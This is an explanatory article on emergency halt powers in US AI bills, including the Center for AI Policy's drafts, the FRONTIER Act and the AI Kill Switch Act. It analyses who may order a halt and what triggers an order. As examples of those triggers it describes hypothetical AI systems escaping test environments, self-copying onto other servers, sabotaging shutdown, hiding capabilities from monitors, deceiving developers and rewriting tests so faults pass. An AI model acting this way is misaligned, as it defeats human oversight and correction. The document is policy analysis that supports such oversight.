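# Emergency halt powers in model AI bills drafted by safety advocates

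## What an emergency halt clause is and who has drafted one

An emergency halt clause is a section of a law that lets a government official order a company to immediately stop training, running or releasing an AI system. The company must obey this order, called an emergency halt order, before any hearing and can contest it afterwards. In the United States, groups that campaign on AI safety have written such clauses into model legislation, which is bill text that an outside group drafts for lawmakers to adopt in whole or in part. Model legislation has no legal force unless a legislator introduces it and the legislature enacts it.

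An emergency halt clause differs from ordinary enforcement mostly in timing. Suppose a company with every permit it needs is training a new system when, on a Friday evening, its engineers find that the system has escaped its test environment and is running copies of itself on other firms' servers. A regulator with ordinary powers can refuse the company its next permit, but the company isn't applying for one. The regulator can impose a fine, but only after establishing a violation, and a fine doesn't shut down the machines. It can also sue for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant quickly, but only if the government has a legal claim, and the company may have broken no rule. Under an emergency halt clause, an official can sign an order that evening, the company must shut down the run on receiving it, and any dispute over whether the order was justified is settled afterward.

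That sequence means a mistaken order does its damage before anyone outside the government has tested the evidence. The drafter therefore has to decide who may sign the order, what that official must show first, what the order may require, how long it lasts and who reviews it. A standing ban on certain kinds of AI is a different instrument. It raises few of these questions because the legislature decides in advance, for every developer, and no official has to find that an emergency exists.

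A halt clause might constrain a power the government already uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If this is accurate, federal officials were already stopping releases informally, and part of the case for a clause is that it would subject those decisions to written criteria and court review.

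### The Center for AI Policy

The most detailed advocacy drafts are two bills by the Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan organisation in Washington that pressed Congress to legislate against catastrophic risks from AI, meaning those that could kill millions of people or cause civilisation to collapse. The group's founding post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, listed Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer, with initial money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. The group sought a power to halt AI projects from the start. Its founders wrote that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that this required them to be "prepared to shut projects down". Green-Lowe was executive director by the time the first bill came out in 2024.

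The organisation lasted about two years. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings on Capitol Hill, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay that a former staff member published in September 2025 ("AIS" is AI safety). When money ran out, Green-Lowe warned in a public appeal that the group would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days, and it did close. The former staff member blames the shortfall partly on funders who set too high a bar for advocacy work and partly on the group itself, which hired too quickly, disagreed about direction and lost two founding members early. The essay was written partly to raise money for similar work, but its author also reports giving the group's mistakes more weight as the writing went on. The Center for AI Policy website remains online as an archive.

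The bills' author no longer exists, so anyone who wants to use them cannot rely on it to revise or defend them. The same essay's author knew of no advocacy organisation still working on concrete, comparably ambitious legislative frameworks. ARI's blueprint, which came eleven months later, fills some of that gap, but it describes what a statute should do without providing the statutory language.

### The 2024 bill and its permit system

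The Center posted the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the 2024 bill) on 11 March 2024. The accompanying page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), describes the bill as corresponding to "Line of Effort 4" of Gladstone AI's Action Plan, a 284-page set of recommendations. Gladstone had consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. The Center praised the plan without endorsing all of it, so the bill is better read as the Center's version of one part of the plan than as Gladstone's own draft.

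The public launch followed on 9 April. In the Center for AI Policy's press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal with the risk fully and that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency". A forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes Politico Pro's report that the draft had no congressional sponsors yet.

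Most of the bill concerns permits, and the emergency clause makes sense only in that context. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading by the blogger thezvi, the bill would create a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The agency would sort AI systems into tiers of concern according to their potential to pose what the bill calls "major security risks". The bill's examples are systems that speed up the development of biological weapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous artificial agents.

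The tiers work as follows:

- A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose a major security risk. At the outset this means any system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps by which developers measure the size of a run. Its developer has no duties.
- A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring at least one such capability. At the outset this means any system at or above 10^24 operations that does not meet the test for a higher tier. The developer registers its training plan in advance, including the location and the maximum computing power, and then tests the system every month. If the system scores 80 per cent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer must report the result and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern.
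- A high-concern system has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or stands at or very near the frontier of AI development. Its developer needs permits.
- For an extremely high-concern system the bill leaves the definition to the agency, which would have 12 months from passage to write it and 30 months to set the requirements for deployment.

Crossing 10^24 operations triggers registration and testing, and permits are required from the next tier up. Even so, thezvi thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. Later drafts suggest that opinion moved toward a higher threshold. ARI's blueprint starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher, and ARI observed in 2026 that only the largest training runs reached that level.

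High-concern systems need four permits. The hardware permit covers a specific collection of machines, and a developer that substantially adds to them has to apply again. The training permit covers one system with the features declared in the application. A third permit allows the holder to possess one set of model weights, the numbers that a system acquires in training and that are needed to run it. The deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users. A panel of three officials, chosen at random from a pool that the Administrator appoints, would decide each application within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. An unsuccessful applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

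The permit and registration rules support the emergency clause, section 16 of the bill. An official can suspend a permit. The agency learns from registration who is training what and where, and a separate section on hardware monitoring would help it find the machines. The drafters also wanted a faster route because of the 60-day period. In the Friday evening example, an ordinary permit decision could arrive two months after the engineers' discovery.

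Some stops would happen without an emergency order. For example, the 80 per cent rule for medium-concern systems obliges the developer to stop based on its own test results. Permit reviewers would also consider whether an applicant for a training permit has a plan for unexpected capabilities, with measures up to a full halt, and whether an applicant for deployment can monitor the system and shut it down if necessary. ARI's blueprint similarly requires developers to write the conditions for stopping into their own safety frameworks, and ARI expects that the government will rarely need its emergency authority as a result. An emergency order is then mainly for cases in which the developer's plan fails, the developer declines to follow it, or nobody foresaw the danger.

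It is less clear how far the permit system extends to specialised software. In thezvi's reading, the makers of self-driving cars, fraud detectors, weather forecasting systems and similar tools would use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, says that the bill "explicitly exempts" benign systems such as weather forecasting models. The difference matters because an official could suspend a fast-track developer's permit in an emergency, while a developer outside the Act would have no permit to suspend.

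### The narrower bill of 2025

The Center announced its second version, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (the 2025 bill), on 29 April 2025. The next day it published the full text, a section-by-section explainer, a cost estimate and a policy brief on a page titled *Model Legislation* (2025). The new bill kept the permits, the hardware rules, the changes to civil liability and the emergency powers. In its announcement, the Center for AI Policy (2025) listed compensation for innocent parties among the emergency provisions.

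The 2025 bill changed the ordinary system by requiring private auditors to examine a developer's safeguards before the developer could receive a deployment permit. A federal office, renamed the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand further safeguards. The bill also has a narrower scope than the 2024 version. It applies only to the largest general-purpose systems, and it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training as well as those who make narrow AI with limited applications. A small company whose training run passed 10^24 operations would have had to register under the 2024 bill but would have no duties under the 2025 bill.

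A spending threshold is sensible for permits because it spares small firms paperwork, but it suits an emergency power less well. The Center described the $1 billion exemption as a limit on the whole Act. If it also limits the emergency section, a halt order could not reach a dangerous system from a developer that had spent $900 million. The problem would grow as training became cheaper. A drafter could avoid it by giving the emergency section a wider scope than the permit sections. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, does roughly this. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the heavier routine duties apply to developers with at least $1 billion of AI-related development spending over three years and gross revenues above $50 million, while emergency orders can reach any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with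 more than 10^26 operations.

The Center's overview page, *Model Legislation*, called the 2025 bill "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, but also something like the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The Center invited congressional offices to use any part of the bill, with or without credit. For offices that found it too ambitious, the Center offered three smaller proposals, on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models. None of the three covered emergency powers, which suggests that the Center saw them as one of the harder parts to win support for.

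### The other texts and where they stand

California's SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, got further in the legislative process than either of the Center's bills. In a 2024 article for Reason, Neil Chilson, a critic of both efforts, named its sponsor as the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation with a similar name. That group backed the bill through its advocacy arm. One draft, which LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* summarises, would have let a developer determine for itself whether a model qualified for an exemption from some duties. The bill did not become law, and by January 2025 MIT Technology Review was calling it "the failed California AI safety bill" in an article archived by the Longterm Wiki.

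A London think tank has argued that British ministers lack the powers to deal with an AI-enabled disaster and should be able to restrict public access to AI models in an emergency, according to TIME's *Preparing for an AI Emergency*. This is a recommendation in a report, not a draft clause.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. Two House bills with emergency powers followed in July. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917), on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, explains that the bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order and requires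 developers to keep the technical means of shutting their systems down. Without those means, a company could not carry out an order to shut down. The second bill, the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce.

Neither bill had become law by early August. On 6 August, Rep. Lieu was still calling for passage that year (Rep. Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Knapp, who works for an advocacy group that wants federal legislation, feared in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that a dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws would defeat the wider effort, including the FRONTIER Act. Legislators wrote both bills, and they are included here only for comparison with the advocacy drafts.

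| Text | Author | Date | Kind of document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (2024 bill) | Center for AI Policy | 11 March 2024; launch on 9 April | Model legislation | No congressional sponsor at launch; the 2025 bill superseded it |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act (2025 bill) | Center for AI Policy | 29–30 April 2025 | Model legislation | In the archive of a group that has closed |
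| Action Plan | Gladstone AI | By March 2024 | Policy recommendations | Advisory only |
| SB 1047 | California legislators, with backing from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm | 2023–2024 session | State bill | Failed |
| *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* | Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6 August 2026 | Policy blueprint without bill text | Advisory only |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (comparison) | Reps. Lieu and Moran | 23 July 2026 | Federal bill | Before the House in August 2026 |
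| FRONTIER Act (comparison) | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | July 2026 | Federal bill | Before the House in August 2026 |

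## Who may order a halt

The 2024 bill divides its emergency power between the President and the Administrator, the head of the new AI agency. Published readings of section 16 differ on whether the Administrator could stop a training run alone or whether the President would first have to declare an emergency.

### The two routes in the 2024 bill

In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson describes two routes to a halt. Acting alone, the Administrator could halt all frontier AI work in the country for six months. A presidential declaration of an AI emergency would add powers to seize and destroy hardware and software, have guards remove people from facilities, and take control of sites and equipment. The Administrator could conscript the FBI and federal Marshals to carry out these orders and could direct other federal law enforcement officers.

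In thezvi's reading, the President can declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk. The declaration allows the President to suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, seize model weights or impose a general moratorium, among other things. His summary mentions no power for the Administrator to act without a declaration. But the bill's catch-all phrase, which he quotes, covers other actions "that the Administrator deems necessary", so the Administrator apparently has a say in the measures taken after a declaration.

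Chilson's account is hostile but more specific than thezvi's, which is sympathetic and covers the section in a paragraph. The two accounts are consistent if the Administrator can impose a temporary stop alone, needs a presidential declaration for anything harsher, and directs the work in both cases. It makes sense to require higher authority for the irreversible step, since a company can restart a paused training run but can't recover weights that the government has destroyed.

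The bill applies the principle unevenly. On Chilson's account, the Administrator alone could stop every frontier developer for six months, but seizing one company's servers would need the President. The industry-wide halt would do far more economic damage. A drafter could keep both routes but limit the Administrator, when acting alone, to orders against a named developer or system.

Anyone who copies the bill should also correct a cross-reference in section 6. As thezvi quotes it, that section preserves the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but in his numbering section 11 covers permit appeals and the emergency powers are in section 16.

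### How far the Administrator can be trusted

The Senate must confirm the President's choice of Administrator, so senators could ask a nominee when he or she would use the emergency power. The bill also has strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's senior staff. According to thezvi, these staff could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation".

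These rules matter more for a halt power than for routine permits. An Administrator with shares in one laboratory could profit by halting its rival, and one who hoped for a job at a laboratory might hesitate to halt it. But the rules also make recruitment harder, because many of the people best able to judge a dangerous training run have recently worked at a frontier laboratory. Although thezvi worries about officials moving between government and industry, he also worries that the rules are too harsh. To make recruitment easier, the bill would let the agency hire faster than usual and pay 150 per cent of base pay in many posts.

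Conflict rules can exclude officials with the wrong financial interests, but they don't ensure that the official in charge is willing to act. Jules Robins, who read the bill after thezvi asked his Twitter followers to, would have been thrilled to see something like it become law, but thought one of its biggest failings was that it was "heavily reliant on top officials very much embracing the spirit of the assignment". For example, the emergency section permits the Administrator to order a halt but doesn't require it, so an Administrator who doubts that AI is dangerous could leave the power unused during a real emergency.

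The bill contains some protection against an Administrator who is not cautious enough. Robins welcomed a provision that gives a second person in the agency legal standing to challenge such an Administrator, but complained that confidentiality could stop the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest from acting. Chilson reports that agency employees could be prosecuted for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties under the bill. That threat would do little to make an Administrator order a halt, because deciding not to use a discretionary power is not refusing to perform a duty.

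These provisions guard mainly against an Administrator who does too little. Robins would have removed some of the bill's checks on power, arguing that the scheme only works with committed officials anyway. But drafters cannot choose who will hold the office in ten years, and an Administrator who wanted to punish a particular company would have the same broad power. Robins also conceded that a framework flexible enough to handle the unknowns of advanced AI would carry some risk of overreach.

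The agency's funding could also affect its willingness to act. Chilson objects that the agency would be funded by the fines and fees it imposes, which gives it a reason to impose more of them. In an emergency, the same arrangement might discourage it from ordering a halt, because a halted industry files fewer permit applications and pays fewer fees. Funding the agency through ordinary appropriations would avoid both problems.

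### What the 2025 bill changed

The 2025 bill renamed the agency, but it is unclear whether its head kept the power to order a halt. In its announcement, the Center for AI Policy promises "specific procedures for government intervention" but does not name the official who would start them. Drafters therefore can't assume that the 2025 bill kept both routes from the 2024 bill unchanged.

The announcement also describes a team of government experts who would track AI developments and supply intelligence to federal agencies. This team could warn whoever holds the halt power. The private auditors could too, but the announcement presents their work as a condition of deployment and lists the emergency powers separately.

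### The Secretary of Commerce and the private auditor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the power to one existing official, the Secretary of Commerce. Under section 8, the Secretary may suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, without any declaration by the President. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, but section 8 explicitly does not require the Under Secretary's agreement.

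The Act also provides for formal warnings from outside the government. A very large developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, must retain a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organization. The auditor has access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. If it determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours at most. The Secretary then considers whether to issue an order but is not required to issue one.

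An auditor is a useful source because it can see inside the company and doesn't depend on the company to report itself, but it may be slow. If the engineers in the Friday evening example told their auditor on Saturday and the auditor reached its conclusion on Sunday, the referral would not be legally due until Wednesday. A drafter who wants quick warning of escaping systems could require a telephone call within hours and allow 72 hours for the written explanation.

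The auditor has good reason to report problems, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if it fails to meet its obligations or if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. The auditor can avoid revocation on the second ground by showing that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. But the problem must appear in a regular assessment report or a supplemental report, and the clause does not mention emergency referrals. If an auditor telephoned the Secretary at once and wrote its report later, the call might not count. Adding emergency referrals to the clause would fix this.

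Smaller developers have no such auditor. Emergency orders can still apply to those above the Act's computing threshold, but the Secretary would have to learn of the danger some other way, such as from the incident reports developers submit to the Under Secretary. The Secretary can act without a referral, so the lack of an auditor affects how soon the government learns of a danger but not its legal power to act.

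### Homeland Security and the governor of California

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt, but only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Director could contribute information about foreign attackers or stolen weights, and Commerce could contribute technical knowledge of the industry. A drafter who starts from ARI's blueprint would still have to add a provision giving the power to an official.

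Chilson claims that California's SB 1047 would have given "additional emergency authorities" to the governor, but he does not quote the provision or explain what the governor could have done under it. This detail matters because a bill can involve a governor in a much weaker way, by having an agency advise on when to use emergency powers that the governor already holds.

Successive versions of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) made the developer mainly responsible for stopping a model. One version required a developer to determine, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about the model. According to the California Legislature's summaries, another version required the developer, before training began, to be able to shut the model down fully and promptly, and a further version required developers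 to report safety incidents to a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. None of these provisions lets the governor order a halt, and Chilson's one sentence is too little to support citing SB 1047 as a precedent for such a power.

### A specialist or the President

The argument for involving the President is that stopping a major company, or a whole industry, is a political decision as well as a technical one. According to thezvi, Presidents can already shut down a dangerous AI project in practice, and elections provide democratic control. He finds it "rather insane" to have a President who cannot tell a frontier project to stop in a real emergency.

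However, elections are a weak check on a single halt order. A company that the government halts by mistake may have to wait years for the next election, and few voters will choose a President based on how the government treated one AI model.

Events in June 2026 show how a White House can use this kind of influence without a dedicated statute. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recounts that federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models without first persuading a court or legislature, and that they asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic found the order so complex that it suspended access for all its customers,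 not just foreigners.

Cato compares the episode to an informal, ad hoc evaluation and contrasts it with a regime whose requirements companies know in advance. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, objects to the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic, which it sees as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It also links the government's treatment of the company to a dispute over a contract for classified work. The two groups disagree about a great deal, so their shared concern about arbitrary executive action deserves some weight. If the Center's account of the contract dispute is right, it illustrates the main danger of presidential control, which is that a president can use a safety power to settle other quarrels.

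A specialist agency reduces this danger but does not remove it. Its staff can test a claim about a model before anyone signs an order, and they have professional reputations to protect. But the President would also choose the Administrator under the 2024 bill, and can fire a Secretary of Commerce who refuses to issue an order the President wants. A specialist agency is therefore best suited to short orders against a single system, where speed and technical judgement matter most. Drafters have good reason to require a presidential decision as well for a moratorium on the whole industry.

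### A new agency or an existing one

The 2024 bill would create a new agency. To test a critic's claim that the draft was incompetent, thezvi asked someone who works on political causes unrelated to AI to read it. This person found the bill professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1", but thought it a serious mistake to create a new agency when an existing one could do the work. They reasoned that a new agency takes time to build up and has to solve problems of logistics and enforcement.

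In reply, thezvi cited the value of a distinctive culture and the ability to move fast and attract top talent, though he still regarded the question as open. His point about speed is persuasive for an agency that already has its staff and habits, but the objection concerns the years before that. An emergency could occur in the first month after enactment, when the new agency might have neither an Administrator nor a way to test a model.

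The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem by giving the power to an official who is already in office, but it does little to set up the supporting staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the position of Under Secretary. The Secretary appoints this official without Senate confirmation, whereas the President appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce with Senate confirmation. The Act authorises no appropriations for the office and gives it no special hiring authority, yet the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write a long list of regulations.

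Under an earlier draft, known as GAAIA, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system of private auditors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's commentary. The LessWrong post says the draft also authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The post is critical of CAISI, citing recent departures and a lack of resources and talent, but doubts that a new office would do better.

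The Department of Energy is another candidate. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the department approve advanced AI systems before they reach the market. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes the department's deep expertise in high-performance computing and national security research, but says civil-liberties advocates and industry are likely to question why an energy agency should hold this power when Congress could create an independent commission.

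For the emergency power alone, an existing official is a better choice than a new agency. Congress can let a sitting Secretary sign halt orders as soon as the bill is enacted, then transfer the power to a specialist agency once that agency has a confirmed head and a working technical staff. None of thezvi's reasons for a new agency requires it to hold the halt power on its first day.

### One official or required consultation

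Consultation can catch an obvious mistake, but its value depends on who gives the advice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary consults an Under Secretary whom the Secretary has appointed. The Under Secretary may know far more about AI, but is poorly placed to resist a Secretary who has already decided. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult officials who lead their own organisations and can object more freely. These officials may also take longer to reach and may disagree with each other.

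Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing even a provisional order, the Act's fastest kind. If an emergency occurs before the first Under Secretary takes office, a developer could argue that the order is unlawful because the Secretary skipped a mandatory step. Adding a sentence that lets the Secretary consult another named official while the post is vacant would remove that argument.

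Requiring consent would be a stronger check than requiring advice, but it would let one absent or reluctant official block an urgent order. A drafter can get most of the benefit by letting one official sign immediately, then requiring the consulted officials to submit written views within a day or two. An objection would not stop the order, but a court or congressional committee could examine it afterwards.

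## What must be shown before an order can issue

Whoever signs a halt order must first establish the facts that the clause sets as its trigger. Some emergency powers in American law begin with a presidential declaration. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a declaration under the National Emergencies Act may unlock powers in other statutes, and the Brennan Center has identified 150 such provisions. The Act does not limit what counts as an emergency, but the statutes that grant the particular powers often set their own conditions. Other statutes need no declaration and let an agency official determine whether the conditions exist. A halt clause that relies on the word "emergency" alone therefore does not limit when an order can issue, and the drafter has to write the conditions into the clause.

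A forward-looking trigger lets an official act before anyone is hurt if they judge that a danger exists or is approaching. The 2024 bill and the FRONTIER Act use this design. The AI Kill Switch Act uses an event-based trigger, which requires the official to find that a listed event has already happened.

### "Major security risk" in the 2024 bill

The 2024 bill's central term is "major security risk". The tier definitions that thezvi quotes explain it through examples such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under the criteria for deployment permits, reviewers would also consider whether a system could itself advance AI capabilities, survive or spread on its own, or contribute directly to catastrophes. These passages describe kinds of danger but give no number of deaths or amount of damage.

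The bill's severability clause, which tells courts what to do if part of the law is unconstitutional, would encourage judges to read the term broadly when they are unsure whether a danger qualifies. It says the Act's primary purpose is to reduce major security risks and that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm.

The emergency trigger requires a major security risk to be imminent, which separates an emergency from the standing danger that the permit rules are meant to manage. If the trigger required only that a system could pose such a risk, many high-concern systems with valid permits would meet it on an ordinary day.

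The bill may not require a risk to be imminent before the President declares an emergency. In thezvi's summary, the President can declare one because of an "AI-related national security risk", and "imminent major security risk" appears only in the catch-all phrase about further measures. On that reading, a President could declare an emergency because a foreign government might steal American model weights at some point in the next five years, then suspend permits across the industry. The bill's supporters seem to have intended a narrower power. The Center's announcement describes powers "to address imminent AI threats", and thezvi defends the clause as a response to imminent threats. A drafter who shares that aim should make imminence a condition of the declaration.

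It is unclear whether the Administrator, acting alone, would have to meet the same test as the President. The summary of section 16 also mentions no duty to record a finding or the evidence for it. thezvi worries that governments allowed to break the law in an emergency will create emergencies to do so. A written finding makes that harder, because it commits the official to facts that others can check. It need not cause much delay. In the Friday evening example, the engineers' report that copies are running on other firms' servers would supply most of the content.

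### The 2025 bill

In its announcement of the 2025 bill, the Center for AI Policy promised procedures for intervention "in the event of an AI emergency", but did not define the term or say whether the government must make a written finding. On its overview page, the group lists the dangers that the bill as a whole addresses: terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, AI that destabilises the international order and leads to all-out war, and AI that escapes human oversight and takes control of the world's resources.

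That list explains the bill's purpose but would make a poor trigger. The Center writes that AI could escape oversight "gradually or suddenly", and if the escape were gradual, there might never be a day when an official could call the danger imminent. If an emergency clause also used the Center's threshold of millions of deaths or the collapse of civilisation, officials could not use it to stop a system likely to kill 10,000 people.

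### "Present or impending" risk in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold in numbers. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

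- giving help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property loss.

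The single-incident rule leaves a gap. If a model helped a gang steal $10 million from each of 200 companies, the losses would total $2 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 200 separate incidents, none of them near the threshold. Adding "or a series of related incidents" would close the gap.

The opening words of the definition closely match those of a California statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. ARI notes that existing state laws on frontier AI mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks. A loose definition does little harm in such laws, since a developer with a harmless model only has to write a few extra pages, but in a halt clause it could allow an order to stop that developer's training run.

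The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition restricts the power less than it appears to, because "present" describes the risk and not the harm. If testers concluded that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but that the work would take about two years, the risk would already exist. The Secretary could therefore call it present and use an emergency power despite having ample time for ordinary procedures. ARI's wording, "present or imminent severe harm", is better because it depends on when people would be hurt. A drafter could go further and require that the harm would probably occur before ordinary procedures could prevent it.

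Section 8 is stricter about written reasons. The Secretary's finding must state its factual basis and principal reasons. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, the department must first prepare a technical assessment that applies them. A Secretary who publishes no methods avoids this step, so the Act would benefit from a deadline for publishing them.

The Secretary can impose the initial halt without the written finding, however. A final order requires the finding, but the Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order against the same or similar activity is in effect. A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, which the Secretary can make without a technical assessment.

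The provisional order must still state its preliminary basis and describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity". The developer receives notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. Section 8 does not specify how likely the catastrophe must be at either stage, so a Secretary could claim to be following the Act whether they acted on a 5 per cent chance or waited for better than even odds.

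### Incidents that companies must report but the government may not stop

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post written for Canary, a group preparing comments for the bill's sponsors, criticises the gap between the Act's reporting rules and its emergency power. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, including unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. All three must be reported even if no one has been harmed, but the emergency power depends on the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. In the author's view, the government can therefore see a lot but "still only act on large events".

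The bill's text supports only part of this criticism. Section 8 requires a risk of large-scale harm, but the harm need not have happened yet. The Secretary can halt an escaped model before it hurts anyone if there are grounds to think the escape could cause harm on that scale. Evading control is also one of the behaviours listed in the definition, so the escape itself helps meet the requirement. Deception is reportable only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition the post leaves out.

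A gap remains for less capable models. If one escapes and copies itself onto a few servers with no prospect of serious damage, its developer must report the escape, but the Secretary cannot order a halt. This limit seems reasonable, because a report takes a few hours of staff time while a halt can cost a company millions of dollars.

The post's points about evidence are more troubling. According to the post, a report need contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the Act gives the government no power to subpoena anything further. The Secretary might therefore know that a model escaped on Friday but not know what it can do, and a finding of catastrophic risk depends on that. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions a separate duty on large developers to report catastrophic risks from their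 models, including risks from internal use. This helps, but the information still comes from the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony. A drafter who adopts a demanding trigger should include a similar power, with test results and system logs due within hours.

### The incident list in the AI Kill Switch Act

In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

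- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

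The deaths and the dollar figure apply to only one item on the list. For the others, conduct is enough, so the Secretary could act against a system that resisted a shutdown command even if it had harmed nobody. An event-based trigger can therefore take effect before any damage occurs if the listed events are warning signs.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* correctly lists loss of control as an alternative to the deaths and damage, but two other public descriptions of the bill are too narrow. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, describes incidents as covered if they cause the deaths or the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the power as arising when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm".

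Other accounts make the trigger sound forward-looking. Rep. Lieu's office describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, a news article on his website, refers to an "unacceptable risk to public safety or national security". Neither test is in the order clause. The nearest language is in a different subsection, under which the Secretary must consider requiring companies to build graduated controls to use when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident". That phrase concerns what companies must be able to do. If the sponsors want the Secretary to act on a credible risk, they need to move that language into the order clause.

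The loss-of-control item is very broad. Its examples include a system that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a fault, and the assistant instead rewrites the test so that the fault no longer shows, it has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, and the Secretary could call this a covered incident. Any order must be proportionate to the incident, which limits the consequences, but a drafter could also require that the behaviour create a risk of serious harm.

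The list is also too narrow in one respect. It treats a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, but doesn't include a person stealing a copy of those weights as a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act at least makes such a theft reportable.

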